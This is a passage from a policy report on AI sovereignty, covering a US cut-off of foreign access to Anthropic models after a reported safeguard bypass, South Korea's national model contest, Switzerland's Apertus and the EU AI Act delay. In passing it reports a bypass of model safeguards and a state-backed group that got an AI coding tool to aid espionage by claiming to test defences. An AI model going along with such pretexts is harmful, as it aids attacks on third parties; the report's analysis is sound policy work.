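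Even so, the officials had reason for alarm. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full hacking ability. Someone who heard about a bypass on Thursday could hardly know by Friday how much further it went, and officials had to decide before the testing that later supported Anthropic.

The remedy is harder to defend. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, so the ban on foreign users addressed the danger only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign and shut everyone out. The ban also took both models away from people using them to defend computer networks, and Rozenshtein points out that it could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the fix. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It had also been in conflict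 with Anthropic for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. All this gave foreign governments reason to wonder whether the next cut-off would have anything to do with safety, though it doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith.

The pressure did lead to some safety work. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official research. According to 9to5Mac, it also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work out procedures for future releases in return for the end of the controls.

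A government with a graduated process might have obtained the same things without a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Washington lacks such a process and so falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were protections against arbitrary decisions. The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested, but they disagreed about this model and about who should have to prove what.

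### How other countries read it

Few people abroad cared whether the bypass was narrow or broad. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to a Peterson Institute analysis cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The Wallstreetcn headline called the letter proof that the United States meant to weaponize frontier models. Chatham House calls the American approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance around the world.

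The order also contradicted American trade policy. Since July 2025 the government had run a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and software, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Selling these packages depends on customers being able to rely on them. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reports that the cut-off angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

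The anger also had a security argument behind it. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model they were testing defences. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that restrictions by nationality are hard to enforce against such attackers. An allied government could therefore lose a frontier model for its own defence while its attackers kept access to something nearly as good.

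The largest sovereign AI projects began before the June letter. The European Union launched InvestAI, its plan to mobilise €200 billion, in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. By April 2026, two months before the letter, there were already enough national programmes for the Center for a New American Security to compile an index of them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present launches by the Chinese developer Z.ai, the city of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese developer Sakana as responses to the letter, but one of these came only a day after it, far too soon to have been built in reply.

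The clearest new commitments came from companies. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that developers and governments would have an agreed basis for deciding when to act. That could make another sudden withdrawal less likely. But Anthropic promised early access and joint testing to the US government, and those promises did not guarantee supply to foreign customers. The withdrawal seems to have strengthened the case for funding that foreign governments had already promised, but there is little evidence that it led them to promise more.

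### Does a country that can be cut off need its own frontier model?

Macron's warning is a good reason to have a fallback, but the June episode gives little support to the stronger conclusion, drawn by many advocates of sovereign AI, that a country must build at the frontier. The shutdown lasted 18 days and affected two models. Anthropic's older models stayed online, as did its competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers who could switch suppliers quickly lost some quality and time, while those who had built everything around Fable lost much more. A national frontier laboratory would have been a very slow and expensive way to solve that problem.

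A wider or longer cut-off would be more serious, so the table compares what different preparations would probably achieve in one. It includes Woodward and Rogoyski's rough costs for several of them.

| Preparation | Rough cost | Use in a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keeps government and essential services running on a weaker model |
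| An open-weight model adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Makes that fallback work better for local users |
| A staff able to test and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Shows which substitutes are good enough for which jobs |
| A competitive frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Replaces the lost model fully, if the country can keep up |

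The last row is much more expensive because the leading models keep improving. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a country that spent $1 billion to match the leaders one year would need $3.5 billion the next and over $12 billion the year after. Growth may now be slowing as power and capital become scarce. Meanwhile, the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so after two years it takes an eighth as much. Many countries can therefore afford to stay a year or two behind the leaders, though very few can afford to keep up with them.

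Building a frontier model wouldn't end the dependence on the United States that the June withdrawal exposed. A country would still need chips, and the US government has controlled chips for longer than it has controlled models. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Many of these projects would leave a country dependent on a different American product.

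The racing model from the previous section supports the same conclusion. Suppose the cut-off raises the distant third country's enmity from 0.5 to 1, because American success is now worth nothing to it. Its expected payoff falls from 0.2 to zero, but it is still too far behind to win by cutting safety. It would do better to regain a stake in American success, for example through a binding promise of access. A country much closer to the frontier could decide that cutting safety is worthwhile. The cut-off would then add to race pressure, and an American safety measure could reduce safety elsewhere.

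The strongest case for building comes from cyber defence, where a year-old fallback may not be enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. An attempt cost about £65. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or prioritising repairs, doesn't need the newest model, but finding an unknown weakness before an attacker does may well need it. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that an older model gives a country a minimum level of defence but not parity.

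But this need is greatest when building is hardest. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. When progress is slow and the gap is small, a cut-off does little harm because substitutes are nearly as good. When progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the power and the motive to restrict its best models, and a middle power has little hope of catching up. For that case they recommend leverage, which means controlling something the American industry needs. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, gives the Netherlands more protection than a second-rate national model would.

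### GPS and Galileo

Europe faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its decades-long alliance with the United States. Russia revived its system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as evidence that allies never fully trust a promise of access, and they think the problem is worse in AI because the models belong to private companies, which answer to shareholders and creditors.

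The history of GPS shows that Washington should expect allies to build their own versions of technology it might withhold, but it is a much weaker argument that they should build frontier models. A navigation system does a fixed job. Once Galileo could tell people accurately where they were, Europe had what it needed, and better American satellites didn't make it useless. A frontier model from 2026, however, will be a poor substitute for one from 2028. Frontier AI also costs far more. The three alternatives to GPS cost tens of billions of dollars in total, while a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly.

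GPS also had no close substitute when Europe decided to replace it, whereas a customer who lost Fable could switch to several other companies the same afternoon. An extra frontier laboratory puts other countries at risk if it hurries to catch up, because it has to contain dangerous models, protect them from theft and decide when to withdraw one, whereas an extra navigation system is harmless to everyone else.

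## Two national model programmes: South Korea and Switzerland

South Korea and Switzerland have each built their own language models instead of adapting foreign ones. South Korea is trying to catch up with the best models through a contest between private companies. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built a model that outsiders can inspect and rebuild, starting from the training data. Neither country has reached the frontier, so their programmes show what a national model is worth to a country that remains behind the leaders.

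### An elimination contest

President Lee Jae-myung's government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. To that end, the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 called the independent AI foundation model project. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many jobs.) The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Yoo (2026), in *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round*, says the project was meant to avoid "technical subordination" to the companies that make those models.

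The ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. The state provides computing power to teams still in the competition. In the third round, each team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost some 40 billion won (about $30 million) to rent for six months, an official told Ahn Se-jun of the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026).

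Each of the first two rounds was scored out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests), 35 for the opinions of outside experts and 25 for those of users. In the first round, ten experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 people who work with AI tried out services built on the models. LG came top with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7.

### Naver and the independence rule

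In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver, which runs the country's best-known search engine, failed a separate requirement that the model be independent. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, independence meant to the ministry that a team had to train its model from scratch with its own architecture, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. No outside licence could restrict the country's control over the model.

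Naver had used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process, and had kept their original parameters. The licence was not a problem, but Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said a team had to reset such parameters completely and rebuild them with data it had secured itself. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply. The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it recruited another start-up, Motif Technologies.

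The rule is stricter than protection against cut-off risk requires, because nobody could have withdrawn the encoders that Naver already held under a free licence. But the rule also tests whether a team could build the part again, and Ryu asked for proof of that experience. A company that has only used someone else's encoder may be unable to build a better one when it needs to and the original developer has stopped publishing. Inherited parameters can also contain flaws that the new owner will struggle to find. The rule therefore provides some security, but it makes teams repeat work that others have already done, and the contest lost one of the country's most prominent AI developers because of it.

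### How much safety counted

Safety counted towards the benchmark points through only one test, which the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, ran in both rounds. In the first round the test was worth 10 points and covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. In the second it was worth 15 points and assessed overall performance, safety and reliability in a Korean setting, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). The published scores show only a total for the NIA test, so the weight given to safety can only be estimated. If the topics counted equally, safety would have been worth 2 points out of 100 in the first round and 5 in the second.

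The other 25 benchmark points in the second round came from an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. Seo Hyo-bin of iNews24 (2026) lists the index's nine tests, which cover areas such as coding, banking tasks and physics reasoning. None measures whether a model helps with harmful requests. The closest to a safety test measures how often a model makes up facts. The experts could also reward safety. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG got credit for working on safe and trustworthy AI, but safety was one of many considerations in a category worth 35 points.

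The scores from the second round, as Choi and colleagues (2026) of iNews24 report them, show what decided the outcome.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark score but was eliminated, mainly because users rated its model lowest. The NIA test made almost no difference. Motif got 11.9 of its benchmark points from the Artificial Analysis index, which leaves 12.7 from NIA, only 0.7 less than the best team's 13.4. User ratings differed by 5 points between the best and worst teams. A team with a month left before the deadline would have gained more by polishing its chatbot than by making it safer.

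The contest set a deadline roughly every seven months and eliminated whoever was behind at that point, though it gave no bonus for finishing early. Motif joined in February 2026 and had a new 314-billion-parameter model ready for the August decision. The government had created a race among developers who were already behind the US and Chinese leaders. There is no public evidence that any team skipped safety tests because of it, but the scoring gave teams little reason to do more than the minimum safety testing and rewarded almost any other use of their time.

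The ministry already had a better tool in its independence requirement, which teams had to meet to stay in the contest. A team that used a borrowed encoder could not make up for it with a higher score in mathematics. A minimum safety standard would have worked the same way. When every team has to pass the same safety tests, none loses its place by taking the time to do so.

### A target that kept moving

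On 18 August 2026, the day it eliminated Motif, the ministry said it might restructure the project because Korean models were so far behind. The three leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the government calculated that its 95% target required more than 57. Motif's model had come closest to the target with 47, ahead of the surviving teams Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31).

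Motif filed an objection, arguing that it had the lowest overall result despite the best benchmark score (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The government dismissed the objection in September. The project had promised both a model that Koreans would use and one that would match the frontier. The ministry's decision to eliminate Motif was defensible under the first aim but much harder to defend under the second.

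Ryu traced the change of plan to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a preview of its Mythos model. He told Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea (2026) that companies and experts consulted between April and mid-June agreed that the competition had moved to a different level. An opposition lawmaker later said the ministry had sent finance officials a draft budget on 29 May, two weeks before the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The cut-off then became an argument for a plan already under way. In July, the ministry said American access controls made an independent model more important and promised one that would rank among the world's ten best by the end of the year, according to Jeong Jong-o of iNews24 (2026).

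The new plan is a separate "frontier AI" project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, puts the government's share at 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion training data. The state will take a stake in the developer instead of giving a grant, and private investors must match its money. The ministry first considered giving the project to the contest's two winners. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that it decided against this because each contestant had been getting about 1,000 chips, and a jump to 10,000 would have looked like favouritism (Seo, 2026).

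Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, of which 4.6 trillion is for chips, data and skilled people to start work on a top-level model, according to Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea (2026). The old contest continues with a focus on industry-specific models and should produce its two winners in February 2027. The ministry hopes to choose the frontier developer as early as that month.

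The government has lowered its aim in one respect. Ryu told Ahn (2026) in October that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic, and that the government wanted something close to the best Chinese models. Those are mostly open-weight models, which Korean companies can already download for free. The money would therefore buy very little new capability, but it would let the country keep going if Chinese developers stopped publishing, and it would provide a model that the military or the intelligence services could trust more than a Chinese one. Bae also mentioned cyberattacks as a reason for the project. These are sensible goals, but it is not obvious that they are worth $3.5 billion to a country with no partners to share the cost.

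Several Korean experts also have doubts. In Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University asks why anyone would use the contest's models once a better one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what the new model is for and how long it will take, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon points out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began. The 95% target was bound to rise as the leading models improved, and South Korea missed it in a little over a year.

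Bae gave the best reply to the first objection, arguing that many industries need a model that is cheap, fast, secure and suited to their work, and that a huge frontier model may be none of those things. If so, the contest can succeed without closing the gap with frontier models, but the ministry should then stop measuring it by that gap.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, a week after the first elimination. Parliament had passed it in December 2024 by merging 19 bills, and it combines support for the industry with rules on safety and transparency, as the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Lawmakers often say that 80–90% of it is about promoting the industry.

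Developers of the largest models have the strictest safety duties. They must identify, assess and reduce risks and maintain a risk management system. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the criteria for these duties include training with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

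It is very unlikely that any model from the contest meets the first criterion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a piece of a word) in the training data. Motif's model uses 13.2 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would have to train on about 1,300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers usually train large models on tens of trillions. The 768 B200 chips that each team had from the state in the second round would also fall far short of the threshold. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, all 768 would do roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, or a ninth of the threshold.

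Even if the frontier project's new chips were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them would pass 10²⁶ operations in about four months. South Korea's strictest safety duties, which have so far applied only to foreign companies, if to anyone, would then apply to a developer that the government partly owns.

The penalties are weak. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, as Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Six months of free chips for one team in the contest are worth over 1,300 times as much. The ministry is also not collecting fines yet, because it has promised a grace period of at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Lee attributes the grace period partly to pressure from companies and partly to the European Union's delay of its own rules.

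The companies' complaints have some basis. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, 98% said they weren't ready to comply, and the Act makes no allowance for small firms without lawyers. Civil society groups may also be right that the Act requires a lot of paperwork but pays little attention to whether the resulting system is safe. Light regulation did little harm while no Korean developer was near the threshold, but the grace period could end in January 2027, just as the government is choosing a developer to cross it. In November 2026 the government said it would amend the Act to support innovation by companies.

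### Apertus and openness as a form of sovereignty

The Swiss programme had no elimination rounds and no target tied to the leading models. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs on Alps, a public supercomputer. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. By the same rule of thumb, training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the South Korean threshold.

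Most developers of open-weight models release the finished parameters but little information about how they made them. The Swiss team also published the training code, the tests, copies of the model saved during training, and the scripts that rebuild the training data. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the whole training process, or change a step and see the effect. The licence lets others use and adapt all of this material.

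Releasing a model openly gives a country control that doesn't depend on exclusive access. No foreign company or government can take Apertus away from a Swiss hospital that has downloaded it. The hospital can also see what data the model was trained on, which it could not do with a model from Meta or Alibaba. Every other country gets the same benefit, so openness offers no advantage over rivals.

Because the Swiss team published its data, it was important to have the right to use it. Website owners can put instructions for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, and in recent years many have used it to turn away AI companies. Developers who respect these instructions usually follow the ones in force on the day they copied the page. The Swiss team instead applied the instructions in force in January 2025 to pages dating back to 2013. It checked the million largest English-language sites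 in its sources and the million largest in other languages, and removed every page from the sites that refused AI crawlers. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the rest by about 4%.

The method treats an owner's silence as consent and doesn't check smaller sites. Some of the best writing on the web probably comes from the publishers most likely to object, so the loss in quality may be greater than the 8% loss of text. Still, the developer let owners object after the fact and lost less than a tenth of the text.

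The team also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word. A language model learns by predicting the next token and being corrected. In training Apertus, the team skipped the correction for about 2% of tokens so that the model would not learn long passages exactly. To test this, the researchers added excerpts from old books to the training data, some of them 128 times. The model could reproduce these no better than books it had not been trained on. The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 passages, all from widely copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many slightly different copies of these works, and the method skipped different words in each, so the model could still learn the full passage.

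The Apertus team also worked under time pressure, though it had no rival. The researchers write that a tight schedule kept them from working out the best learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Late in training, they tried a faster number format that raised speed by 26%, but switched back when the model's errors jumped. For later versions, they are considering designs that use only part of the model at a time, as Motif's does.

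### Safer, or only less capable?

The table compares the larger Apertus model with three others available at about the same time. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight. OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is fully open like Apertus and has less than half as many parameters. All figures are percentages from the Apertus report.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
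|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests not used in development | 51.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 64.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Average of five tests of cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus scored lower than both open-weight models in every row. The science questions have four possible answers, so its 30.6% is only slightly better than guessing. An American model even scored higher on questions about Switzerland. However, Apertus beat Llama at translating between German and Romansh, the smallest of the country's four official languages, in all six written forms the team tested. OLMo, a smaller open model, did better than Apertus on general tests, which suggests that openness alone doesn't explain the gap. Covering 1,811 languages may have weakened Apertus's English.

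Apertus's safety results were ordinary. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it did about as well as other fully open models and slightly worse than the best open-weight ones. HarmBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, including ones about biological weapons and cybercrime. Apertus did worse on it than most fully open models and about as well as open-weight ones. On direct requests without trickery, it did about as well as other fully open models. The researchers also tested for toxic language, tried some high-risk requests by hand and ran safety tests in several languages, though these covered far fewer languages than the model was trained on.

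Apertus's developers chose not to train it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Since users of an open-weight model can train its safeguards away, the developers left this protection to whoever runs the model as a service. Their reasoning makes sense for a determined attacker, but a school or a small company may run the model without adding a filter. In their report, the developers warn users to do more testing before they deploy it.

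Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because it is difficult to make a model produce information it was never trained on. The Swiss team removed the 5% of documents it rated most toxic in each of nine languages and replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The filters targeted abuse, prejudice and personal details, not knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer.

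Apertus is safer than its competitors for people whose writing or personal data might have ended up in it. The evidence suggests that its lower misuse risk comes from its lower capability. A model that barely beats guessing on science questions can't give much help to someone making a biological weapon, even if it never refuses to answer. That protection would disappear in a much more capable version with the same approach to safeguards. Developers of a fully open model near the frontier would need to filter out dangerous knowledge carefully before training, because nobody could add the protection later.

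### What each country gained

South Korea now has several companies that can train a large model from scratch, and domestic services already use some of their models. Upstage worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, to run its model on domestic processors. Switzerland has fewer people with these skills, most of them at universities, and a public supercomputer for them to work on. Both countries still depend on Nvidia's chips for their next models.

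South Korea has gained far more capability than Switzerland. The Korean model scores 47, compared with 63 for the best models, which is good enough for much office work and programming, and the company that built it had only a small research staff. The Swiss model was less capable than free alternatives at release. Most Swiss users who wanted a capable model on their own servers would have been better off with an open-weight model from abroad, unless they needed Romansh or had to know what was in the training data.

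The Swiss approach has a clear advantage in allowing inspection, and a dispute in the Korean contest shows why that matters. In July 2026 an American company, AfterQuery, reportedly contacted the teams and offered data that would raise their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look for signs that a team had trained its model to the test, and Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But it sees only a model's answers, as an industry source told Seo (2026) in August, and answers alone can't show how a team trained the model. With Apertus, a sceptic could search the training data for the test questions.

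The same problem affects safety. A tester who sees only a model's answers may miss a harmful ability that appears under unusual conditions. Access to the training data gives the tester a better idea of where to look. Publishing everything would provide that access, but it would be dangerous for a model close to the frontier. A developer could instead open its data and training records to a state body such as South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which has existed since November 2024. As a part-owner of the frontier developer, the government will be in a good position to insist on this.

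## The delay of the European Union's AI rules, and how other governments regulate

South Korea gave its companies a grace period partly because the European Union was delaying its own AI rules. The European delay is a useful test of race pressure because several leaders defended it by pointing to the United States and China. If they were right, the rules were holding Europe back in the race, and delaying them gained some speed but reduced safety.

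The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers both uses of AI and AI models. It treats a use as high-risk if errors could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Examples include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in lifts or medical devices. Companies that supply such systems must control the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system is robust.

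The Act's other main duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, however their customers use the models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In 2026 the EU delayed the rules on high-risk uses but left the rules on general-purpose models almost unchanged.

### From the proposal to the final law

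The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the high-risk rules would have started once companies had technical standards or other help in following them. For stand-alone systems, the latest possible date was December 2027, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

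The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, replaced this condition with fixed dates. These are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules won't start sooner, even if the standards are ready a year ahead. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

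The table shows the main dates before and after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
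| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will affect some systems well beyond these dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before the rules start exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. The Act already exempted existing systems, but the delay gives makers of stand-alone systems 16 more months to qualify. Suppliers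 to public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Many of these exemptions may be short because software changes often. But the rule gives a company a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would make its product safer.

### What the EU loosened and what it added

The law also loosened some of the high-risk rules. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Industrial machinery will get its own AI requirements under a separate law. Companies with up to 750 employees can now use some of the simpler procedures the Act had reserved for smaller firms, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

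The Commission had wanted to go further. It proposed ending companies' general duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and the requirement to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their makers have judged harmless. Parliament and the Council kept weaker versions of both duties. Companies must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, and they must still register those systems, but with less information.

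One addition is stricter than anything the Commission had proposed. After a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for this purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, which were previously optional. A provider that learns of a way round its safeguards must take reasonable corrective steps.

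The law also gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so OpenAI, for example, would answer to it for ChatGPT as well as the model underneath. The office can inspect a company's premises and order the company to give it access to a system. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

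Using these powers will require staff. The Commission estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

### Why the EU delayed the rules

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, such as robustness, and leaves standards bodies to decide what companies should measure and how. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, each company has to interpret the law for itself and may have to redo the work later. Many countries were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products. Parliament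 and the Council concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much.

Late standards are a credible explanation for the delay. The Commission first tied the delay to the standards, which would have been a strange choice if it simply wanted weaker rules. But late standards don't explain why the EU also narrowed its definition of a safety component or relaxed the duty to train staff.

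Cost explains more of the package, though the estimated savings are small. The Commission estimated that all its changes together would save between €297 million and €433 million. The higher figure is about 0.2% of the €200 billion that the EU hopes to mobilise through InvestAI. The Commission also expects savings from clearer rules, but did not estimate them.

The Commission also prepared no impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, since the EU could have delayed the rules only for small companies, for example, or kept the original date for the most sensitive uses. In an assessment, the Commission would have had to weigh the savings against the harm that unregulated systems might do in the extra 16 months.

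The competition argument was most prominent in Berlin, where leaders held a summit on European digital sovereignty the day before the proposal. The French and German governments both backed the Commission's plans, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025). The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, supported a 12-month pause, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. She said that "the United States and China are leading the way in the AI race" and that Europe could not risk hindering its companies, according to a Euronews report republished by Youboox. President Macron said, "We need to innovate before we regulate" (DW, 2025).

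The Council of the EU made a milder version of this case when it adopted the law. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". It traces the simplification programme to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economy, including Mario Draghi's on competitiveness.

Some critics suspected American pressure. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who later signed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, went to Brussels on 24 November 2025, five days after the proposal, and offered lower tariffs on steel and aluminium in exchange for looser technology rules. He promised "a cool steel and aluminum deal", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). His department said that he had urged a "balanced approach" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce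 Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels*).

The Commission publicly rejected the offer. Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) quotes Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera as saying that the EU's digital rules were "not up for negotiation". But Eunews (2025) wrote that the simplification package "already winks at US multinationals". According to RazomUA's *U.S. demands EU loosen digital rules in exchange for lifting tariffs*, members of Parliament and civil society groups had voiced this concern for weeks, and the Commission strongly denied that it was justified.

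American pressure is the weakest of the four explanations. EU leaders had called for simpler rules before Trump was elected, and the Commission was already consulting on the AI changes in spring 2025. The dispute in Brussels was also mainly about other laws. Euronews (2025) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, responded by defending the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which cover the market power of large platforms and the content on them. The EU then kept the rules Washington would have most wanted removed, those on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. It also gave the AI Office more power over those companies' products. The threat of tariffs may still have made European officials more willing to compromise.

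The critics have a stronger case on the contents of the law. It extends an exemption that can last for years, and the Commission never weighed the harm this might do. Some relief was reasonable in August 2026 because the standards were late. The EU's wish to compete helps explain why it also trimmed duties that had nothing to do with standards.

### Whether the delay affected frontier development

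The delayed rules, which cover high-risk systems, had almost no effect on how fast anyone could build a frontier model. A developer can train, test and release a frontier model without supplying a high-risk system. The rules matter when someone sells AI for a purpose such as hiring or lending, or puts it into a medical device.

Simpler AI rules for banks and hospitals could indirectly help European developers that sell to them, such as France's Mistral, by bringing in more revenue to spend on training. But Mistral is some way from the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places its models below 10²⁶ training operations, California's legal threshold for a frontier model. A modest rise in sales would not close that gap, and whether Europe should try to close it is disputed.

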